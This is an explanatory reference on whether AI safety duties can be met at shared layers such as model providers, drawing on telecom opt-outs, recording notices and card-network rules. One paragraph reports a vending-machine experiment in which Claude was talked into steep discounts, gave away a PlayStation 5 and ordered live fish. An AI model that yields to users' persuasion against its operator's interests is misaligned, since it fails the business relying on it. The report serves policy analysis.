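# Meeting AI safety duties at a shared layer: what telecom, recording and payment rules show

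## How a shared layer can carry out a legal duty

When a person in the United States replies STOP to a marketing text, the network that carried the message can block further texts from that number to that phone. The business that sent the text has the legal duty to stop, but the network can carry out that duty for every business that sends texts across it.

The phone network is a shared layer, meaning a network, model, API or platform that many businesses use and that can apply one rule to all of them. (An API is the interface through which one company's software sends requests to a model that another company runs.) Telecommunications, online meetings and card payments have relied on shared layers for years. AI can now use them too, because many products run on a few general-purpose models. Legislators have begun to require that AI products tell users they are talking to a machine, mark generated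 images, or take special care with minors, and they often place these duties on the business whose name is on the product. A model or an API could do some of this work for every business that uses it, but other parts depend on facts that only the individual business has.

### The AI supply chain

The model provider, the company that trains a general-purpose model and offers it to others, is at the top of the chain. It chooses the training data and the safety training, and it holds the test results. It also knows how much computing went into training the model. This matters in Europe because the EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, as *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) notes. A change the provider makes to the model reaches every product that runs on it.

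A provider that also runs the API sees each request, which contains the customer's standing instructions, the user's latest message and any earlier conversation the customer's software includes. Each request is tied to a paying account. The provider can refuse the request, filter the answer or close the account. It cannot see the screen where the answer will appear, and it does not know who is typing unless someone tells it.

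Some businesses reach the model through a cloud platform, which runs models from several providers on its own machines. The platform holds the customer's account and handles the traffic, and the provider may see neither. The platform can cut a customer off but cannot retrain the model. Some researchers propose cloud companies as regulatory intermediaries because they sit between developer and customer.

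The deployer is the business that puts the AI product in front of users; several US state laws call it the operator. A company that sells a homework helper to schools, for example, knows that its users are eleven years old, that their parents signed a form, and that a teacher can read the conversations. It also writes the model's standing instructions, designs the screen and decides whether a person checks anything. The users know their own circumstances best, but they can change only what they type.

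Real chains involve more roles. Teichmann also identifies fine-tuners, who train an existing model further to change its behavior, and integrators, who build a model into a finished product that somebody else may deploy. One large company can fill every role. When different firms fill them, each depends on paperwork from the others. The provider's documentation goes down the chain to the integrator, and logs and incident reports are supposed to go back up.

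### Four things a shared layer can do

The simplest action is blocking, as when the phone network stops a sender's texts after the recipient replies STOP. A shared layer can also add a notice or a mark. A meeting service announces to everyone on the call that recording has begun, and an image generator can write a machine-readable label into each file it produces.

A shared layer does less when it only passes on a signal. An operating system can send an app a signal that its user is under thirteen, but the app's deployer must still decide how to respond, and the child is not protected until it does. The signal does mean that the deployer can no longer claim not to have known the user was under thirteen.

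Finally, a shared layer can make access conditional on a contract. Card networks govern shops this way, through the banks that connect the shops to the network. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2019) describes regulators who require large firms to police their business partners, as Facebook does with app developers. The firm must write a right to inspect the partner into its contracts, and must pressure or punish the partner when an inspection finds a violation. Van Loo sees a promising tool for regulators short of money, but also a danger of "unaccountable authority" in private hands. Contracts can cover conduct that never crosses the network, such as how a shop stores its customers' data, but they control that conduct only to the extent that someone inspects it.

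### Who performs, who answers and who pays

The party that performs a safeguard may not be the one that is legally answerable when it fails, or the one that pays. In the texting case, the network performs the block, but the sender stays answerable to the customer and the regulator. If the block fails and the sender has to pay damages, its contract with a messaging supplier may let it recover the money, or may say that the supplier owes nothing.

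Employment law offers a well-studied example in vicarious liability. Under this rule, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit on the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. In *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, Reinier Kraakman (1998) reviewed the economics of the rule, starting with why it matters which side the law holds liable if the two can shift the cost between themselves by agreement.

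The main reason to hold an employer liable is that employees may be unable to pay damages. People who could never pay have too little reason to take care, and an employer who faces no liability has no reason to press them to take more. Where both sides could pay and can bargain easily, it makes little difference which of them is liable.

This reasoning partly applies to AI. If the homework company has two employees and no assets, a law that holds only that company liable leaves an injured family with little compensation and gives the model provider little reason to check what the company is doing. A clause in which the company promises to cover the provider's losses is worth only what the company can pay. But a provider does not direct its customers as an employer directs staff, and the customer may well be a bank far richer than the provider. Kraakman reports the economist Steven Shavell's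 warning that outside large enterprises and their employees there is "no natural presumption" about which side has more money or can monitor the other. Holding a party liable for a risk it cannot monitor is unlikely to reduce accidents.

One party can perform a legal duty while another remains answerable for it, so the deployer usually has a residual duty, which is the part it still owes after the shared layer has done its part. For example, a customer who phones a shop to ask for no more texts has sent no STOP message, so the network has nothing to act on and the shop must record the request itself. Similarly, a mark that the model provider writes into an image does not help viewers if the deployer's software removes it before publication.

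### Kraakman's gatekeepers

The best-known account of when the law should enlist a third party is in an earlier article by Kraakman, *Gatekeepers* (1986). *Gatekeepers* defines gatekeeper liability as liability on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. Kraakman had in mind mostly white-collar cases, such as accountants and lawyers whose help a fraudulent company needs to sell its shares.

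Kraakman set four conditions, which *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) reproduces. The misconduct must be serious, and workable penalties on the wrongdoer must fail to deter it. Private incentives for the gatekeeper to prevent it must be missing or too weak. The gatekeeper must be able and willing to prevent it reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers". Legal rules must be able to induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent third parties, whose dealings with the gatekeeper become slower or more suspicious.

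The third condition is hard to meet, because a provider that refuses to help write malware prevents little if the customer can quickly get the same help from a competitor.

Kraakman also sorted gatekeepers by what they do. Whistleblowers report wrongdoing to the authorities. Bouncers turn people away on simple criteria. Chaperones have a long, close relationship with a client, whose conduct they monitor and influence in detail. Accountants can be chaperones because they come to know the business. Zittrain doubted that the operators of online message boards could do the same, since they would have to understand everything their users posted and judge whether it was true. An API provider with thousands of customers is in much the same position and would be a poor chaperone for most of them, though it could plausibly act as a bouncer.

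Two American libel cases show how the law can discourage a gatekeeper from screening content. In 1991 a court held that CompuServe, an early online service, was a passive distributor of a newsletter on its system, believing (wrongly, according to Zittrain) that the company could not screen what people uploaded. In 1995 another court held its rival Prodigy to the stricter standard for publishers because Prodigy tried to screen out objectionable messages. The court acknowledged that Prodigy might now prefer to be more passive. Congress overrode the decision the following year, but any rule that increases a company's liability because it looks for problems gives it a reason to look less.

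A more basic objection comes from *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017), which argues, in the context of corporate fraud, that gatekeeper liability is difficult, perhaps impossible, to justify to sceptical policymakers. Because this liability is added to that of the wrongdoer and the wrongdoer's company, its supporters must show that the combination deters misconduct more cheaply than the alternatives, which depends on many conditions. The objection is strongest when the law makes one firm pay for another's misconduct, and weaker when the law requires a network to take a cheap mechanical step, like blocking a number, without changing who is liable.

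### Calabresi's cheapest cost avoider

Kraakman's theory requires a wrongdoer, but many AI failures have none, as when a chatbot gives a bad answer to an honest question. The usual starting point for such accidents is the work of Guido Calabresi, a law professor and later a federal judge, who wanted accident law to minimise the combined cost of accidents and their prevention.

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, develop the principle in steps. If nobody knows whether a benefit is worth its cost to society, the cost should fall on the party best placed to compare the two. For accidents and pollution, that suggests the party who can avoid the harm most cheaply. If it is unclear who that is, the cost should fall on the party who can most cheaply correct a wrong choice by making a deal with whoever should have borne the cost. Calabresi calls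 this party the "best briber".

A safeguard's cost includes the business it wrongly blocks as well as the expense of running it, as some invented figures show. Suppose 1,000 deployers would each spend $2,000 to screen for a certain kind of dangerous request, or $2 million in all, and the model provider could catch the same requests with one $300,000 filter. On these figures, the provider is the cheapest cost avoider. Now suppose the filter also blocks legitimate questions from doctors and security researchers, and the 100 deployers who serve them each lose $20,000 in business. The filter's total cost rises to $2.3 million, which makes screening by the deployers cheaper.

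The fallback also applies here, because a provider already has a contract with each of its direct customers and can change the terms for all of them, whereas a small deployer has little hope of renegotiating with the provider. A legislature that cannot tell which side should act therefore has a reason to start with the provider and let it pass tasks down by contract. That reason is weaker if the provider uses its bargaining power to pass the cost down as well.

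Calabresi (2005), in *Neologisms Revisited*, lists four approaches: prohibit the conduct, charge those at fault, charge the cheapest cost avoider, or charge the best briber. Any of them could in principle reach the best result, and Calabresi treats which one does so in practice as an empirical question. Prohibition requires the lawmaker to know the most, and the best-briber rule the least. A statute that orders every model provider to install a particular filter requires a lot of knowledge, because its drafters must already know that the filter works and that the provider is the right place for it.

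### Five questions

We can draw a short test from these two bodies of work for whether a duty suits a shared layer. The list is this reference's own way of sorting duties, not a legal standard.

1. Is a breach recognisable there? This is Kraakman's condition about detection at a reasonable cost. The word STOP is easy to recognise. Whether a piece of financial advice suits the person who asked for it is not something the text of one request will show.
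2. Is one response right for all? Calabresi's sum includes the losses of everyone for whom the common rule is wrong, and Kraakman's innocent third parties belong here too.
3. Is the layer unavoidable? Kraakman asked about the wrongdoer's market alternatives. For AI these include rival providers and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the provider's servers.
4. Has its operator a reason to act? The reason may be legal, commercial or reputational. Kraakman's second condition cuts both ways here: if the operator already has a good reason, the law may not need to add one.
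5. Can errors be corrected? Somebody has to notice the mistake, have the power to reverse it, and do so before the damage is done.

Neither Kraakman's list of conditions nor Calabresi and Melamed's includes the fifth question, whether a business that a filter wrongly shuts out can get back in. Kraakman did weigh the harm that gatekeeping does to innocent people. Calabresi and Melamed wrote about correcting errors, but they meant a cost that the law had placed on the wrong party and that a bargain might shift. The question matters more than usual at a shared layer because a single mistaken rule affects every customer on the same day.

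Kraakman's first condition is left out here because it concerns the earlier question of whether a gatekeeper is needed at all, which it isn't if direct enforcement against the wrongdoer would be enough.

### Providers or deployers first

People who discuss AI duties in general terms tend to start from one end of the AI value chain or the other. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) invited public comments on AI accountability, and its *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) sets out the case for each starting point.

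The case for giving these duties to providers is that they make the early decisions about a model, know things about it that customers cannot find out, and can foresee generic dangers such as help with malware. Some dangers also lie outside any product's intended use. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, told NTIA that testing a system only as it is intended to be deployed is insufficient, and that proper evaluation needs access to tools such as fine-tuning. A homework company lacks the access and staff to do that kind of evaluation.

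The argument for placing duties on deployers is that risk depends on the context in which a system is used. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, urged regulators to concentrate on operators because, it argued, they make the decisions that matter most for society. Tests before release miss some risks, and a deployer can make a safe model less safe by training it further or using it for something its makers never intended. For the same reason, the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to arrange human oversight and keep logs for at least six months. After a recent delay, those rules apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

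*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment that supports both sides. The AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine, and in the first month Claude lost money, partly because employees talked it into steep discounts. With better models and a second AI agent acting as chief executive, results in Anthropic's own offices improved substantially. The same system then went to the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The good results at Anthropic did not carry over to the newspaper, which supports the deployers' point about context. But how readily a model gives in to a persistent customer depends partly on its training, which a newspaper cannot change.

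NTIA proposed sharing responsibility according to role, with information about intended uses passing down the chain and information about actual effects passing back up. This is sensible, but it leaves open which role should take which duty, and it depends on the information arriving. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it often will not, because AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, widen the existing gaps between what model providers, system builders and deployers know. They also argue that disclosure duties do not adequately deal with responsibility spread over so many parties.

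## Text-message opt-outs and recording notices

American businesses text their customers from several kinds of phone number, and a reply of STOP works differently on each. Opt-outs are handled most strictly on toll-free numbers (those beginning with 800, 888 and similar codes), where the phone network itself enforces them.

### A STOP reply on a toll-free number

Suppose a furniture shop advertises a sale by text from a toll-free number, and a customer replies STOP. According to Vonage, a company that sells calling and texting through an API, this is what follows:

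1. The network blocks further texts from the shop's number to the customer's phone.
2. The customer gets a fixed reply, which starts with "NETWORK MSG", confirms the block and explains how to lift it.
3. The shop receives a copy of the STOP message and can update its own records.
4. If the shop texts the customer again from that number, the message fails and the shop gets an error code.
5. The customer can lift the block by texting UNSTOP or START.

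Neither the shop nor its messaging company can switch any of this off. *Opt-out keyword handling (SMS STOP Filtering) for Toll-Free SMS*, a help page from Vonage's competitor Twilio, explains that this layer sits outside Twilio's own systems. *Toll-Free Opt-Out Words*, from a third company, Telnyx, gives the same reason why Telnyx's customers cannot change the keywords or the wording of the reply.

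The customer therefore does not have to rely on the shop being careful or honest. Even if the shop never reads replies, or loses its opt-out list when it changes software, it cannot text the customer again from that number.

### A STOP reply on an ordinary number

On an ordinary ten-digit number, the messaging company itself blocks texts to customers who opt out. Twilio recognises eight keywords by default: STOP, STOPALL, UNSUBSCRIBE, CANCEL, END, REVOKE, OPTOUT and QUIT. When one arrives, Twilio adds the customer's phone to a block list, sends a confirmation and passes the message on to the shop's software. It then rejects any later text from the shop's number to that phone.

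This filter covers more opt-out keywords than the toll-free network, which accepts only "stop", but it still works by simple matching. Only a one-word message triggers it, so "STOP PLEASE" does not.

The sender also has much more control. A shop can choose its own keywords, add other languages and rewrite the confirmation. It can also ask Twilio to turn off the default filter for its whole account, but must then handle every opt-out itself. This flexibility helps a shop whose customers write in Spanish, but it makes the customer's protection depend partly on how the shop has set up its account.

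The block normally covers only the number that most recently texted the customer. If the shop uses three numbers, it has to stop texts from the other two itself, unless it has grouped the numbers in a Twilio feature that keeps a shared opt-out record and it sends its texts through that feature. Since March 2026, Twilio has also applied opt-outs from ordinary texts to RCS, a newer message format, and vice versa. Some senders display a name instead of a number. Customers can't reply to those texts, so the sender has to offer another way to opt out.

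### The FCC's rule on withdrawing consent

Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) administers, a business generally needs a person's consent before it texts them with an autodialer or calls them using an autodialer or an artificial or recorded voice. The FCC calls all of these robocalls. In 2021 the Supreme Court read "autodialer" narrowly, as equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator, so many texts to a shop's own customer list fall outside the consent rule. The separate do-not-call rules can still apply to those texts if they are marketing.

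In 2015 the FCC decided that people could withdraw consent in any reasonable manner, and it wrote that principle into its rules in FCC (2024). Businesses must comply within a reasonable time, no more than ten business days, and may send one text to confirm the request. They must treat the replies "stop", "quit", "end", "revoke", "opt out", "cancel" and "unsubscribe" as withdrawals. Cooley's *New FCC Rules Limit When You Can Send Commercial Calls, Texts* (2024), a law firm's summary, adds that other wording also counts if a reasonable person would understand it as a request to stop.

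The technical filters do not match this list. The toll-free network acts on only one of the seven replies. Twilio's default filter lists OPTOUT but ignores messages of more than one word, so it would apparently miss "opt out" typed as it appears in the FCC's list. Requests that the filters miss are still legally valid, and the sender has to act on them without help from the network.

Under the "revoke all" provision of the FCC's 2024 rule on opt-outs, a person who opted out of one kind of automated message from a business would have opted out of every kind. The FCC delayed the provision in 2025 and again in January 2026, then replaced it by a 3–0 vote on September 30, 2026, before it had taken effect (Gayed, 2026, *The FCC Rewrote Its Robocall Rules Before They Ever Took Effect*).

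The reasons appear in a draft of the replacement order, the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026). Under "revoke all", a customer who replied STOP to a bank's payment reminder would also have lost fraud alerts and login codes, perhaps without realising it. Banks, utilities and consumer groups asked for a change, and no commenter opposed one. The American Bankers Association cited a survey in which 62% of respondents worried that the rule would hurt them by cutting off messages such as fraud alerts, though the banks had their own reasons to want the rule removed.

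The new rules took effect on November 25, 2026. Wiley Rein's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes two main changes. A business may now treat an opt-out from an informational message as covering only that category of message, but an opt-out from marketing still ends all marketing robocalls and texts from that business. A business may also require people to opt out in a specified way, such as replying with a listed keyword or using a particular website, if it says so clearly in the message or call. If it doesn't specify a way, it must still honour any reasonable request.

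The second change makes the legal duty easier to automate. Banks had told the FCC that software to recognise free-form requests was expensive, and other businesses complained of having to read replies by hand. One industry group alleged that some people wrote ambiguous replies in order to sue. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, accepted exclusive opt-out methods if they were easy, automated and clearly disclosed. But a customer who misses the disclosure and makes the request in an ordinary sentence may now have no right to an answer.

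The first change makes the law differ from how the toll-free network works, because the network blocks texts by number and can't distinguish a fraud alert from a payment reminder. If a bank sends both from one toll-free number, replying STOP still ends both. The bank can avoid this by using a separate number for each category, but then a customer who wants no texts must reply STOP to each. The National Consumer Law Center had asked for an automated way to opt out of everything at once. The FCC is seeking comment on that proposal and on whether ten business days is too long, with replies due by December 28.

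### "Please don't text me again"

Suppose the furniture shop uses an autodialer to text the customer its sale advertisement, so the consent rule applies. The customer replies "please don't text me again", and a few weeks later the shop calls.

Neither filter catches a request to stop written as a whole sentence, so the message goes to the shop's software like any other reply, and the shop has to read it. A reasonable person would understand the message as a request to stop, so the shop must honour it within ten business days.

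If the shop had clearly stated in its text that STOP was the only way to opt out, the consent rule would no longer require it to act on the customer's sentence. But according to the FCC's draft, the rule change does not affect the existing opt-out methods for telemarketing, so ignoring the message would still be risky.

The customer asked for no more texts, and the shop called instead. Whether it was allowed to depends on the kind of call:

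| The later call | Position under the FCC's rules |
|---|---|
| A recorded voice advertises another sale | Prohibited once the shop has had its time to comply, because a marketing opt-out covers automated calls as well as texts |
| A recorded voice gives a delivery time | Still allowed if the customer consented to such calls, because it is not marketing |
| An employee dials by hand to advertise a sale | Outside the consent rule, but the do-not-call rules may prohibit it |

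The FCC's wording gives the shop little support for treating "don't text me" as a request to stop only texts. One request in reply to marketing ends all marketing robocalls from the business, and the definition of a robocall includes both calls and texts. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2024) read the earlier version of the rule the same way.

If the customer had typed STOP, the network would have blocked further texts from the shop's toll-free number, but the recorded sales call would still have gone through. To stop the call, someone has to connect the text to the shop's calling list, know what the recording advertises and count the days since the request. The shop has all of that information, often in two departments that use different software. It therefore still has a considerable duty even when the network's block works perfectly.

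### Registration and signed calls

Blocking one number achieves little if the sender can switch to another, so the phone industry also tries to identify senders. US mobile carriers require businesses that text from ordinary ten-digit numbers to register their identity and the purpose of their messages, and messaging companies block traffic from businesses that have not registered. Registration lets a carrier trace a sender and cut it off, but the carrier still does not know whether a particular recipient agreed to the messages. The FCC's *Targeting and Eliminating Unlawful Text Messages* (2024) also requires mobile carriers to block texts from a number once the FCC notifies them about it.

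Companies that carry voice calls must also register in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, and other phone companies must refuse calls sent directly by a provider that the FCC has removed from it. Keith (2026), in *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*, reports that the FCC has removed more than 1,400 companies since January 2025. This figure measures enforcement activity, not how many unwanted calls those companies carried or how many of their customers moved to another provider.

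The evidence is better for caller-ID authentication, which the industry calls STIR/SHAKEN. When a call begins, the caller's phone company attaches a digital signature with one of three grades. An A means the company knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number shown. A B means it knows the customer but has not confirmed that right, and a C means it knows only where the call entered its network. The recipient's phone company can use the grade to decide whether to deliver the call, label it as suspicious or block it.

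The newest figures come from TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software and gathers data from hundreds of phone companies that use it. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, the highest share TransNexus has recorded. Eleven months earlier the figure was 38.0%, an 18-month low, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025). In August 2026, 33.8% of all calls had an A grade. The shares for the three grades add up to 47.5%, and TransNexus does not account for the other signed calls.

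Calls often lose their authentication signatures by passing through older equipment that does not use internet protocols. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* suggests that some providers may choose such routes to hide their identity. The large carriers have mostly solved the problem of lost signatures among themselves. TNS (2025), a company that analyses calls for carriers, found that 84% of traffic between seven leading US phone companies was signed and verified in the first half of 2025. It traced the problem to smaller carriers that had not fully replaced their old networks.

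A good grade is also weaker evidence of a legitimate call than it should be. Across all the calls in TransNexus's August data, 1.6% of those with an A were robocalls, compared with 7.8% of those with a C, so the grades carry some information. But TransNexus also found that the ten providers with the highest proportion of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. Providers grade their own customers' calls, so a careless or dishonest provider can give out top grades freely. Fraudsters also use SIM boxes, devices that hold many mobile SIM cards and make bulk calls look like calls from ordinary phones. By early 2026, TNS was reporting that an A gave less assurance that a call was legitimate.

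The FCC responded in spring 2026 with *Enhancing STIR-SHAKEN to Combat Illegal Robocalls* (2026), which proposes stricter standards for grading calls and tougher checks on the companies that pass calls along. The FCC cannot simply ban callers from displaying a number other than the one they are calling from, because the practice has honest uses. For example, a business may want its main number to appear when an employee calls from another line (FCC, 2026).

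Unwanted calls have not clearly fallen as more calls have been signed. YouMail, which makes a robocall-blocking app, estimates the national number of robocalls each month. Its estimate for June 2026 was just over 4.25 billion (*U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June*, 2026), about 12% more than in October 2025 (*U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025*, 2025) but below the peak of about 5 billion in April 2025. These estimates include wanted calls, such as appointment reminders. As a rough check, complaints to the national Do Not Call Registry rose by about 26% in 2025 after falling for years (Gephardt, *Utah spam call complaints surge after years of declines*, 2026).

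These figures don't show what would have happened without signatures, and people may complain more for reasons unrelated to call volume. A STOP reply identifies exactly which messages the customer does not want, while a signature identifies, at best, who is calling, and somebody else must judge whether the call is welcome.

### From the beep tone to the spoken announcement

Recording notices also began with the telephone network. In 1947 the FCC required anyone recording an interstate call to use a device that beeped at regular intervals, so that the other person would know. It applied the requirement through the phone companies' tariffs, the published terms on which they served customers. A customer who recorded without the beep could lose phone service. In the 1980s the FCC began to allow recording without the beep if everyone on the call had consented beforehand or if a spoken notice was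 given at the start. The beep-tone rule is no longer in force.

The beep came from equipment connected to the line, so a person who held a tape recorder against the earpiece could record without the other caller hearing a beep. The phone company could threaten to disconnect that customer, but it had no way to detect the recording.

Phone makers and meeting services now build the notice into the recording function. When an iPhone user records a call with Apple's own feature, the phone plays an announcement to both sides that the user cannot turn off. Google's phone app also announces recordings. Zoom and Microsoft Teams show participants a notice when someone uses the built-in recorder, and Zoom can play a spoken one. Small businesses that use these features don't have to write their own announcement or remember to make it.

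### Notice and consent

Some laws require people's consent to a recording, not just an announcement. US federal law generally allows recording a conversation if one participant consents, and that participant can be the person recording. About a dozen states, including California, require everyone's consent to record at least some private conversations.

In practice a notice often produces consent, because people who hear it and stay on the line have arguably agreed. Under Washington State's statute, announcing the recording to everyone on the call in a reasonably effective way counts as consent, if the announcement is also recorded. The California Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), a case about a brokerage that secretly recorded its clients' calls. It said a business could comply by telling people about the recording at the start of the call,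 since anyone who objected could hang up.

That reasoning is weaker when someone joins after the announcement or cannot realistically leave. An employee in a disciplinary meeting may hear the notice but have little choice about staying. Microsoft Teams offers a stricter setting that prompts participants to agree before it records them. This gives the organiser better evidence of consent but does not make it easier for that employee to refuse.

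Consent also covers only certain uses. A patient who lets a clinic record a call for its files has not obviously agreed to let a software company train a model on the patient's voice. The standard announcement that a meeting is being recorded usually leaves out who will receive the recording and what they will do with it. The meeting service's provider may not know this if the organiser later uploads the file somewhere else, so the organiser has to find out and explain it to the participants.

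### AI note-takers

AI note-takers transcribe and summarize meetings. Some join as an extra participant, listed under a name such as "Otter Notetaker". Other participants can see the note-taker, ask about it and have the host remove it, although its name is easy to miss in a crowded list.

Other note-takers never join the meeting. Granola, for example, runs on a user's computer and captures sound from the microphone and sound going to the speakers, which together contain the whole conversation. The meeting service sends audio to that computer as it would to any participant's, and it plays no announcement because nobody has pressed its record button. The computer's operating system may show the user that an app is using the microphone, but other participants can't see that indicator.

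A program on a participant's computer can record a meeting much as a tape recorder held to the earpiece records a phone call, but with far better results. The meeting service can announce only the recordings it makes or permits, and it cannot inspect every program on a participant's computer. An operating system is better placed to detect the recording, since apps need its permission to use the microphone, but it would still need a way to tell the people at the other end. Apple can announce recordings on iPhone calls because it controls both the recorder and the phone app.

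The duty to tell people, and to get their consent where the law requires it, therefore stays with the person who uses the note-taker and their employer. The note-taker's maker can help by offering a message to post in the meeting chat, but the message protects the other participants only if the user sends it.

Lawsuits have begun to test who is liable. In August 2025 Justin Brewer, a Californian without an Otter account, sued Otter.ai in federal court. He alleged that the company's note-taker recorded him in a Zoom meeting without his consent and that Otter used such conversations to train its systems. In December 2025 an Illinois resident sued Fireflies.AI, another maker of note-takers, under a state law that restricts the collection of voiceprints. The complaints contain only one side's allegations. Both suits concern tools that join the meeting, so even a ruling against the companies would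 not directly settle how courts should treat software that stays on one person's computer.

An earlier ruling, in *Ambriz v. Google*, matters more to companies that supply a shared layer. People who had phoned large businesses sued Google, alleging that its call-centre software had monitored their conversations. Google argued that it was merely a tool of those businesses. In February 2025 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case, reasoning that Google could count as a third party to the calls if it was capable of using them for its own purposes, such as improving its AI models. The ruling did not decide whether Google had broken the law, but it suggests that a supplier can reduce its legal risk by giving up any right to use the calls, regardless of what notice its customers give callers.

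### The five questions applied

The network can recognise a breach when a text follows a STOP reply, because it needs only the two phone numbers and that one word. It cannot recognise a breach when the person opted out in a polite sentence instead, or when the breach depends on what is said in a later call. A meeting service can always detect when its own recorder is running, but usually not when someone else's is.

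A spoken recording notice takes an honest user a few seconds, so it suits almost everyone. The main exception is a person with a lawful reason to record secretly, such as someone collecting evidence of threats in a state where one person's consent is enough. The toll-free block can do more harm, because a customer who opts out of payment reminders may also lose fraud alerts from the same number.

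**Is the layer unavoidable?** Every text from a toll-free number must pass through the network to reach a customer, though the sender can try another number or call instead. A single participant can avoid a meeting service's recording notice by using a separate app on their own computer.

Some operators have more reason to act than others. Phone companies face FCC orders and annoyed customers. Meeting services have a commercial reason to announce recordings, because they sell to employers who do not want to be sued for secret recording. The maker of a note-taker that works without a visible bot has a weaker reason, because some customers choose the product so that nothing interrupts the meeting.

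Errors with opt-outs and recording notices can be only partly corrected. A customer who sent STOP by mistake can text START, as the fixed reply explains, but may miss a fraud alert in the meantime, and no later text will undo that loss. With recordings, the serious error is a missing notice. The user can delete the file afterwards, but by then the other participants have said things they might have kept to themselves.

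## How card networks make merchants follow rules

A toll-free network can stop an unwanted text because the text passes through it. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard rely mainly on contracts with banks, because they cannot inspect a shop's computers and usually see the price of a sale but not the goods.

A typical card payment involves five parties. The customer gives a card number to the merchant, which passes it to its acquirer. The acquirer is the bank or processor that connects the merchant to a card network and is responsible for that merchant. It sends a request across the network to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card, and the issuer approves or refuses it. The merchant has a contract with the acquirer but usually none with the network.

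### From Mastercard's rulebook to a shop's bank account

Suppose an online shop sells prescription painkillers to anyone who asks. Rule 5.12.7 in the rulebook of Mastercard (2025) prohibits merchants from putting illegal sales through the network. It also prohibits lawful sales that, in Mastercard's "sole discretion", may damage its goodwill or reflect badly on its brand. The rule reaches the shop in five steps:

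1. Mastercard writes the rule and alone decides what it means.
2. The acquirer must make sure that the shop obeys, and answers to Mastercard if it doesn't.
3. If Mastercard learns about the painkillers, it can notify the acquirer, which must promptly make the shop stop.
4. Mastercard can charge the acquirer $200,000 for that one shop. The charge is $2,500 a day instead if the acquirer can prove that the sales began less than 80 days before the notice. (Eighty days at $2,500 comes to $200,000, so the daily rate is always the cheaper one.)
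5. The acquirer recovers the money from the shop.

The last step depends on the acquirer's contract with the merchant. *The U.S. Payment Card Industry* (Cannon and McCormack, 2010) uses a Wells Fargo contract as an example. The merchant promised to follow the networks' rules and to cover any liability its sales created for the bank, and the bank could deduct network fines from the card takings it owed the merchant. Under such a contract, the bank can collect a fine without the merchant's further agreement.

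Acquirers have good reason to avoid risky merchants. Cannon and McCormack report that the average acquirer's fee in 2005 was 0.28% of sales. At that rate, an acquirer must process about $71 million in sales to earn $200,000. It can charge a risky merchant more, but its right to recover a fine from that merchant is worth little if the merchant disappears.

If the acquirer closes the shop's account, the shop can apply to another acquirer. However, Mastercard may list a merchant that broke rule 5.12.7 in MATCH, a database that acquirers check before they accept a new merchant. Many acquirers treat a listing as a ban, although it is not formally one. Only the acquirer can ask Mastercard to review the fine. It must ask within 30 days, and Mastercard's decision is final.

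Visa also holds acquirers responsible for supervising merchants and the agents who sign them up. Merchants could not read either network's rulebook until after a Senate hearing in 2006, and Visa still leaves some security and competitive details out of its public version.

Cannon and McCormack, a merchants' lawyer and a payments consultant, doubt that the fines are enforceable. US contract law generally lets a party claim compensation for a breach but not punish whoever committed it, and the networks collect separately for card issuers' losses. No court had clearly settled the question when they wrote.

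### The card-security standard

A thief who copies card numbers from one careless shop can use them at thousands of others. The networks therefore require merchants to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), a list of 12 requirements such as encrypting card data and restricting which employees can see it. The PCI Security Standards Council, an industry body, writes the standard but does not enforce it, according to its *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* (2018). The networks enforce it through the acquirers. Most merchants certify their own compliance each year, but large ones may need an outside assessor.

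The best-known compliance figures come from Verizon, a telecom company that also sold PCI assessments. eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014) reports that only 11.1% of the companies Verizon studied met every requirement in 2013, up 3.6 percentage points from 2012. Verizon (2015) found that nearly 80% of businesses still failed an interim check.

Compliance then rose sharply to 55.4% in 2016. Dark Reading's *Payment Security Compliance Takes a Turn for the Worse* (2018) reports a drop to 52.4% in 2017, the first in six years. Compliance fell further to 36.7% in 2018 and 27.9% in 2019, according to American Banker's *Full PCI compliance dips while security threats mount* and Verizon's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* (2020).

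The 2019 figure rests on 334 compliance reports, so it may not represent merchants in general. A company that misses one control counts as a failure, just as one that misses fifty does. All of the figures predate the current version of the standard. Still, they suggest that a contractual duty backed by fines did not keep most of these companies fully compliant. This is partly because assessors see a company only occasionally. Digital Transactions quotes Verizon's warning that passing proves compliance only "at that moment", and only for the systems in the sample.

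PYMNTS's *Nearly Half Of Global Firms Fail At Payment Security* reports that none of the breached organisations Verizon investigated was fully compliant at the time of the breach. This is some evidence that complying with the standard helps prevent theft, since we would otherwise expect at least some of them to have been compliant. But the evidence is weaker than it first appears, because investigators look much harder for failings after a theft than annual assessors do.

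### Keeping card numbers away from merchants

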